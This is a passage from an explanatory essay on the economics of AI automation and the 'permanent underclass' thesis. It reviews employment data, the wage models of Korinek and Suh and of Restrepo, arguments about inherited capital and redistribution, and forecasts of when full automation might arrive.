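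Finally, the studies cover different periods. The Danish records end in 2024, while Dominski and Lee's data include only two quarters in which AI agents were in common use. The gap in the payroll data was still widening in mid-2026. Early studies that found no effect may well have been right about the period they covered, but they are weak evidence about 2027.

### Clerks before cooks

So far, entry-level office workers have been hit before cooks and cleaners. This order is closer to the one Grey expected, and it counts against the claim that machines take low-wage service work early, at least for this technology. Home health aides, whose work is little exposed to AI, are a clear example. Their numbers have grown in ADP's records, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) shows larger gains for those aged 22 to 25 than for any other age group.

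Workers in exposed occupations also include receptionists, bank tellers and customer-service staff, many of whom have no degree. Dominski and Lee found a decline of about 10 percent among young workers without degrees, larger than the decline among young workers in general. In the payroll data, experience also gave less protection in occupations with few graduates, where the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers as old as 30. For people who leave school at 18, office jobs like these have been one of the main alternatives to working in a restaurant or a shop.

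If people who can't get office work take service jobs instead, they could push down pay there. There is little sign of this yet. In October 2026, pay in restaurants and hotels was rising faster than average. The share of recent graduates in jobs that don't need a degree has risen slightly over three years, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that it is still lower than in 2017 and in the aftermath of the 2008 recession. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found no shift of young graduates into work outside their field. Both findings cover all graduates, so they could be true even if graduates from the most exposed subjects are moving to worse-paid industries.

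A rough calculation suggests why. Restaurants, shops and cleaning employ about 31 million Americans. Even if all 1.5 million missing office workers looked for jobs there, and far fewer have, the number of workers would rise by about 5 percent. George Borjas's *The Labor Demand Curve Is Downward Sloping* (2003) estimated that a 10 percent increase in competing workers lowers pay by 3 to 4 percent, and many economists think the true figure is smaller. Service pay would then fall by at most 2 percent, less than half of what restaurant and hotel workers gained, before inflation, in the year to October 2026.

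The effect would be much larger if office work collapsed. If half of the 32 million white-collar jobs disappeared and everyone who lost one turned to service work, the number of people competing for that work would rise by half. By Borjas's estimate, service pay would then fall by 15 to 20 percent, though nobody knows whether the estimate holds for so large a change. Service pay rose after 1980 despite an influx of displaced clerks, and it could rise again if AI makes office services cheaper and people spend the savings on services such as meals and haircuts. But the 16 million people who lost their office salaries would spend less on those services.

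Minimum wages would stop pay from falling that far in many states. Employers would have more applicants than jobs, and they would probably choose the former office workers over people with less education. In that case, most of the people left without work would be those who already cooked and cleaned for a living, even if no machine could yet do either job.

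## Whether most workers could lose their income for good

Office workers who lose their jobs can move into restaurants and shops only while those businesses still need people. In the version of the permanent underclass thesis that spread in 2025 and 2026, machines will one day do every job, leaving no such work to move into. Economists have modeled what would happen to wages in that case, and their results differ widely, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much work machines can do, how fast firms can build them and what else is scarce.

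### The phrase returns

The idea returned as an online joke in the technology industry, where people told one another to make money quickly to "escape the permanent underclass". The New Yorker wrote about the joke in 2025. Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley, brought it to a wider audience in a New York Times essay of 30 April 2026, for which she interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts. Sun explains in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026) that believers think people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can replace all human labour. After that, they expect the rich to put the machines to work and everyone else to live on welfare with no way to rise. A 23-year-old company founder told her that his friends saw this year as a "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

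The argument is about bargaining power. Employers pay workers because they need them, and an underpaid worker can leave. If capital can do all the work, employers lose nothing when a worker leaves. Income then depends on what a person owns, and people who own nothing can't save to buy assets because they have no wages. Myrdal's underclass lacked schooling, but in this version schooling doesn't help, so a software engineer without shares would be no better off than a dishwasher.

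Many of the people worried about this are highly paid. Datastream's *The Permanent Grind Class* describes top earners in the industry who now ask how much money they need to survive, rather than how much they need to retire. In an essay quoted by Sun, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of an "underclass" that would begin with people of "lower intellectual ability" and grow as AI overtook more of the population.

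The fear seems sincere. Sun's sources in the industry were gloomier in private than when she was recording. But they are a small group with unusual experience. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, her follow-up to the essay on jasmi.news, she points out that software, one of the easiest jobs to automate, is "the only job that most AI researchers have ever had".

### New tasks

Automation has not impoverished most workers so far, and the usual explanation is that it also creates work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate its effects on the total amount employers pay in wages. Leaving out some smaller effects, their account comes to:

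growth in total pay = growth in output − displacement + new tasks

Machines that take over tasks reduce the share of output that goes to workers. They also make production cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks that people do better than machines raise the workers' share again. Suppose output grows by 2 percent in a year, displacement takes 0.7 percentage points off the growth in total pay, and new tasks add back 0.35. Total pay then grows by 1.65 percent, so workers' share of output falls even though their total pay rises.

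Those figures for displacement and new tasks are Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States from 1987 to 2017. In the previous forty years the two effects almost cancelled out, at 0.48 and 0.47 points a year. The later shortfall of 0.35 points a year adds up to about 10 percent of total pay over three decades. Wages can still rise despite a loss that large. The estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred both effects from changes in each industry's labour share that they couldn't otherwise explain.

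*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured new work more directly. Census clerks keep an index of about 30,000 job titles that people write on their forms, and add new titles as they appear. They added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. The researchers compared editions of the index and estimated that most Americans now work in specialities introduced since 1940. CGP Grey's list of old occupations used categories too broad to show these new specialities.

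A new job title doesn't always mean a new activity. People had looked after fingernails long before 2000, and the title appeared because enough of them were doing it for a living, which is still new employment.

The researchers also matched the text of American patents to occupations. A patent counted as automation if it resembled workers' tasks (a 1976 machine for sorting post) and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced (a 1999 method of strengthening fingernails). New job titles appeared where augmentation patents were common. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and employment fell in the occupations they affected. The results held when the researchers used only the changes in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that the results arose because growing occupations attracted inventors.

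So a machine that replaces a worker won't necessarily create a new job. New jobs have to come from other inventions or from changes in what people want, such as the extra care that an ageing population needs. Autor and colleagues also found signs that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not increased it any more strongly than before. They warn that their measures are too crude to settle this.

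Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paying factory and office jobs. Since then, it has gone mostly to well-paid professionals and, to a lesser extent, to low-paid service workers. Many of the professional tasks are among those generative AI now does best, and robots may eventually do the service tasks. The history of new work is good evidence that people keep finding things for one another to do, but throughout that history no machine could do most of the new jobs as soon as they appeared.

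### When wages rise and then collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) drops the assumption that people will always be better than machines at something. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. The paper divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. At this level of detail, new jobs are mostly new combinations of old tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before chatbots existed. New jobs would therefore protect workers only if they included tasks that machines still couldn't do.

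Wages stay above what a machine earns as long as:

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. When the condition holds, people work only on tasks that machines can't do, and there are few enough people for those tasks to pay well. When it fails, there are too many people for those tasks, so some do work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to the return on a unit of capital.

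The table applies Korinek and Suh's formulas to one of their examples, which has ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that depend heavily on one another. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
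| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model economy, wages rise until machines can do 82 percent of tasks, then fall by 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent. They rise at first because automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. If machines do everything in a restaurant except the cooking, a much larger business depends on the cook, who can demand high pay. An economist looking back from the peak would see only rising pay, as in the earlier comparison with horses. The fall is gentler if the tasks depend less on one another.

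The table keeps capital fixed, but firms build more machines when machines become more useful, and this helps workers by keeping labor scarce. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. With the values they use for saving and productivity, faster automation raises long-run wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, wages collapse. These thresholds are very optimistic for workers because Korinek and Suh assume that the stock of machines can eventually grow by 18 percent a year. If it grew more slowly, slower automation would be enough to cause the collapse.

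They simulated four cases.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest very slowly | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

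The last case is the most useful for thinking about the present, because it resembles a world where AI takes over office work quickly but plumbing and nursing remain hard to automate. Wages recover in this case because firms eventually build enough machines to make workers scarce again. A worker who was 25 at the start would see the recovery in mid-career, but one who was 55 probably wouldn't benefit much.

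Wages can also collapse without full automation if the economy depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh assumed that such a resource earned a tenth of all income, wages in their business-as-usual scenario peaked after about ten years, and labor stopped being scarce after 25. Extra machines become less worthwhile as the resource runs short, so firms build fewer of them, and automation outpaces growth in the stock of machines. I would expect a model like this to have also predicted trouble for wages during the industrial revolution, when land was just as fixed.

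Wages rose anyway over the following two centuries, partly because technology made workers and land more productive without replacing anyone. The simulation leaves out that kind of progress. When Korinek and Suh let machines speed up research in another version of the model, wages did better.

### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo, one of the two economists behind the work on new tasks, assumes that AGI arrives and that computing power then grows without limit. He advises Anthropic on economics. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, finds that work doesn't disappear and wages don't fall to zero. They settle at a ceiling:

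wage = A × C

C is the computing needed to do the worker's job, and A is the value of what one unit of computing could produce elsewhere. If the computing needed for an hour of a lawyer's work could instead produce $40 of goods, nobody will pay the lawyer more than $40 an hour. A lawyer who charges $39 will still find clients, because hiring a person frees the computing for other uses. If the same computing could produce only $2 of goods, the ceiling would be $2 an hour. The model doesn't establish which figure is more realistic.

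Whether better software lowers the ceiling depends on which work it improves. If only lawyers' work needs half as much computing as before, their ceiling falls to about $20. If all work needs half as much, each unit of computing also produces twice as much, so A doubles and the lawyer still earns $40.

The share of income that goes to workers nevertheless shrinks toward zero. Suppose all the people in an economy can do as much work as 100 units of computing, and each unit earns $1,000. Workers then earn $100,000 between them, which is half of all income if the economy has 100 units of computing and 1 percent if it has 9,900. With that increase, the owners' income rises from $100,000 to $9.9 million while the workers' income stays the same. A falling labour share therefore doesn't have to mean falling wages, in this model or in the official statistics. Whether the workers are an underclass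 depends on whether the word means being poor or being left behind.

Restrepo goes further and argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much as they did before automation began. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce as before and earn their old wages. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain much less certain, because Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas real workers would start from one that is already partly automated.

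In the table of Korinek and Suh's example, wages are 1.0 with no automation and 1.0 at the end, so workers lose nothing by Restrepo's comparison. But somebody who started work when machines did 82 percent of tasks would lose 85 percent of their pay. People in the zone without AI would also need farmland and energy, and would have to outbid the owners of data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this and answers that wages and rents together would still rise, though that would not help a worker who rents.

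Some customers may insist on having a person do the work. Restrepo thinks that with enough computing a machine could make up for the lack of a human touch, so even a therapist's pay has a limit. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom a machine can't replace because people watch sport to see other people struggle. In Korinek and Suh's model, society can reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. The disagreement is about whether customers would refuse the machine at any price or only at today's prices. Both kinds of work probably exist, but nobody knows whether customers would refuse a machine at any price in enough jobs to employ most people.

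Restrepo's long run may also be far off. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a single brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. This comparison is a poor guide to timing, because software already does some jobs with far less computing than a brain uses, but it suggests that a shortage of chips could slow automation. In that case, wages in Restrepo's model change gradually and total pay rises throughout. But if chips are plentiful and software is the constraint, each advance can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once.

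Thompson and colleagues expect a slow transition because machines often cost more than the people they could replace. They cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. In October 2025 they also pointed out that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, was only 16 percent, compared with 62 percent for the average person. But in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Cost may still slow automation, but a low test score is weak evidence that the transition will be slow.

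### Inherited capital

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay they posted at the end of 2025, that inheritance will matter more if wages come to matter less. Its title refers to Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), which argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless governments or disasters prevent it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. When a country kept adding machines, it ran short of people to operate them, so wages rose and the return on machines fell. They argue that this will stop happening once machines can operate other machines.

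Without wages, a family's wealth grows at its rate of return times the share of that return it saves. Suppose one family has $10 million, another has $10,000, and both earn 5 percent a year. If both save the same share, the first will always be a thousand times richer, which is what people mean when they say that classes will freeze. But rich families can afford to save a larger share. If the first saves 80 percent of its return and the second 20 percent, the first is more than 4,000 times richer after 50 years. Today a child of the second family could close part of the gap by earning high wages, for example as a surgeon.

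Trammell and Patel concluded that only steep taxes on capital could prevent extreme inequality, and that countries would have to cooperate because capital can move abroad. The usual objection is that such taxes discourage investment and so lower wages. This objection is much weaker after full automation, because in Korinek and Suh's model the wage then no longer depends on the number of machines. It is much stronger before that point, when building more machines keeps workers scarce. The best time economically to introduce the tax might therefore be after full automation, but by then the rich might be powerful enough to block it.

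Families also lose fortunes by dividing them among heirs, spending them or investing them badly. But a fortune that grows at 4 percent a year triples in 30 years, so three children could each inherit as much as their parent did. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, replied to the essay that people will keep wanting things from other people, so everyone would still have something to sell. This is the same objection as the one about athletes and therapists, and it has the same weakness.

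*硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026), a Chinese commentary, makes a different objection, that the elite are too confident about their own position. It compares them to the European aristocrats who owned most of the land and led most of the armies until the First World War. It argues that modern elites live off privileged information, control of sales channels and large organisations, and that AI undermines all of these. Its best example is Chegg, an American homework-help company that has lost more than 99.5 percent of its peak market value. Owning shares does not guarantee a place among the winners, so advice to escape the underclass by saving hard is riskier than it sounds. But owners as a class can still do very well when some of them lose, because none of the money that Chegg's shareholders lose to the shareholders of an AI company reaches people who own no shares.

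### Whether voters could still redistribute

An economy like Restrepo's could easily afford to support everyone, provided the owners could be made to pay. Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 60 of it. If output then grows tenfold while wages stay the same, workers earn 60 out of 1,000. A 6.4 percent tax on the other 940, which goes to the owners, would double every worker's income.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in 2025, that this difficulty could be insurmountable. They drew on the "resource curse", in which a government funded by oil doesn't need to educate its people or keep them happy because it doesn't depend on taxing their earnings. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect in every country. Companies and governments that get their income from machines would have little reason to invest in people, and people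 would gradually lose the power to make them do so. Drago and Laine proposed spreading the ownership and use of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before that happens. Amodei has made a similar argument, telling Axios that democracy depends on "the average person having leverage through creating economic value".

The evidence from oil is less alarming than the term "political resource curse" suggests. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put the money into a public fund. The political scientist Michael Ross, who did much to establish the idea of the curse, found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil had helped autocracies survive since about 1980. The evidence that it brings down established democracies is much weaker. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found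 no general tendency for resources to make governments more authoritarian. However, even an oil state usually needs people to staff its offices and army. A fully automated state would not, and there is no historical example to show how it would behave.

Pensioners are a better reason for optimism. Most of them produce nothing an employer would pay for and can't threaten to strike, yet governments in rich democracies rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. Pensioners also have allies an underclass might lack, since nearly everyone expects to be old one day and workers feel they have paid for their own pensions in advance. But an underclass that made up most of the population would need fewer allies.

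Payments can still shrink when they depend on a yearly political decision. Brain's working model was Alaska's oil dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the expected payment to help close a budget gap, and Alaskans lost about $1,000 each even though they could vote. A share in the fund that each person owned outright would have been harder to take away.

China doesn't fit Drago and Laine's theory well, because its government doesn't depend on voters but worries a great deal about unemployment. jasmi.news reports that officials see work partly as a way to keep people off the streets, and that an arbitration panel in Beijing ruled it illegal to dismiss somebody because AI could do their job. Fear of unrest can protect people who have no economic value to the state, but only while unrest is dangerous to the government, which is why Brain gave the government in *Manna* robot police.

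Polling suggests that American voters would support action. According to Sun, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 79 percent worried that the government had no plan to protect workers, and that a federal job guarantee was popular but a universal basic income was not. Shor presented these results at a fund-raiser for a campaign on the subject, so he had a reason to emphasise them. The preference for jobs over cash is a problem for most of the remedies in this debate, from Brain's stipend to a tax on capital, because they assume that people will accept money instead of work.

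AI companies have said they favour redistribution but have done little to bring it about. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, a 32-hour week and a public fund giving every citizen a stake in AI companies. When Sun asked which bills it supported, the company gave no examples. A political group partly funded by OpenAI's president had spent more than $2 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wanted to tax AI to pay for direct payments. Bores had also introduced safety rules for AI developers, which may have been the group's main objection. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Sun that a permanent underclass was "basically a societal choice" and that society could pay for many more teachers and nurses. At the time, Anthropic had not endorsed any economic legislation to do this.

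Thompson and colleagues point out that political power could also affect wages directly. The models assume that competing employers pay workers what they add to output. If the owners of a few AI companies came to dominate the government, they might be able to pay workers less than that.

### What people expect

According to Sun, most economists and AI experts do not expect a permanent underclass. She still thinks the idea deserves attention, because AI could disrupt millions of careers without replacing everyone. Economists who study the long run disagree about whether work will last. Korinek thinks no job is safe once AI can outperform people at everything, while David Autor expects new industries to meet wants that nobody has thought of yet.

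Investors have been more confident, and in 2026 David George of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI companies, published a rebuttal of the permanent underclass theory. According to jasmi.news, he argued that cheaper software leads people to want more software, and that pessimists wrongly treat the amount of work in the economy as fixed. George's firm would benefit if the public stopped worrying, but his argument is respectable and much of the history since 1940 supports it.

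Sun replies that demand for software can rise without raising demand for programmers. While AI is better than junior engineers but worse than senior ones, companies that want more software hire more senior engineers. If AI becomes better than senior engineers too, companies can meet the extra demand without hiring anyone. This is the same turning point as in Korinek and Suh's table, applied to one occupation. George describes the phase in which wages rise, but he would need a reason to think the economy will stay in it.

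Others expect demand to move toward work where people value a human presence, such as care and coaching. Sun doubts that enough people could afford it. When her therapist doubled the hourly rate, she stopped going and talked to Claude instead. She worries that many people would end up serving the very rich while using cheap software themselves, which would leave them employed but not much better off than the thesis predicts.

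Forecasts of how soon machines could do all work vary widely. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer. The survey is also old for this field, and is now useful mainly for showing how much a question's wording can affect the answer.

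In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI will be transformative, but that the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If they are right, a long tail of work will remain for people, and there will be time to build the machines that keep workers scarce.

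Dwarkesh Patel moved in the other direction the same month. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* he wrote that he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check, so Kapoor and his colleagues could accept all of this progress and still doubt that AI will improve as quickly at management or nursing.

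Ege Erdil, who also wrote *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gave later dates in a debate with other researchers on 27 November. He estimated about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He is a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so he has no obvious reason to make full automation sound distant. A person who was 30 in 2026 would be 44 in 2040, more than twenty years from an ordinary retirement.
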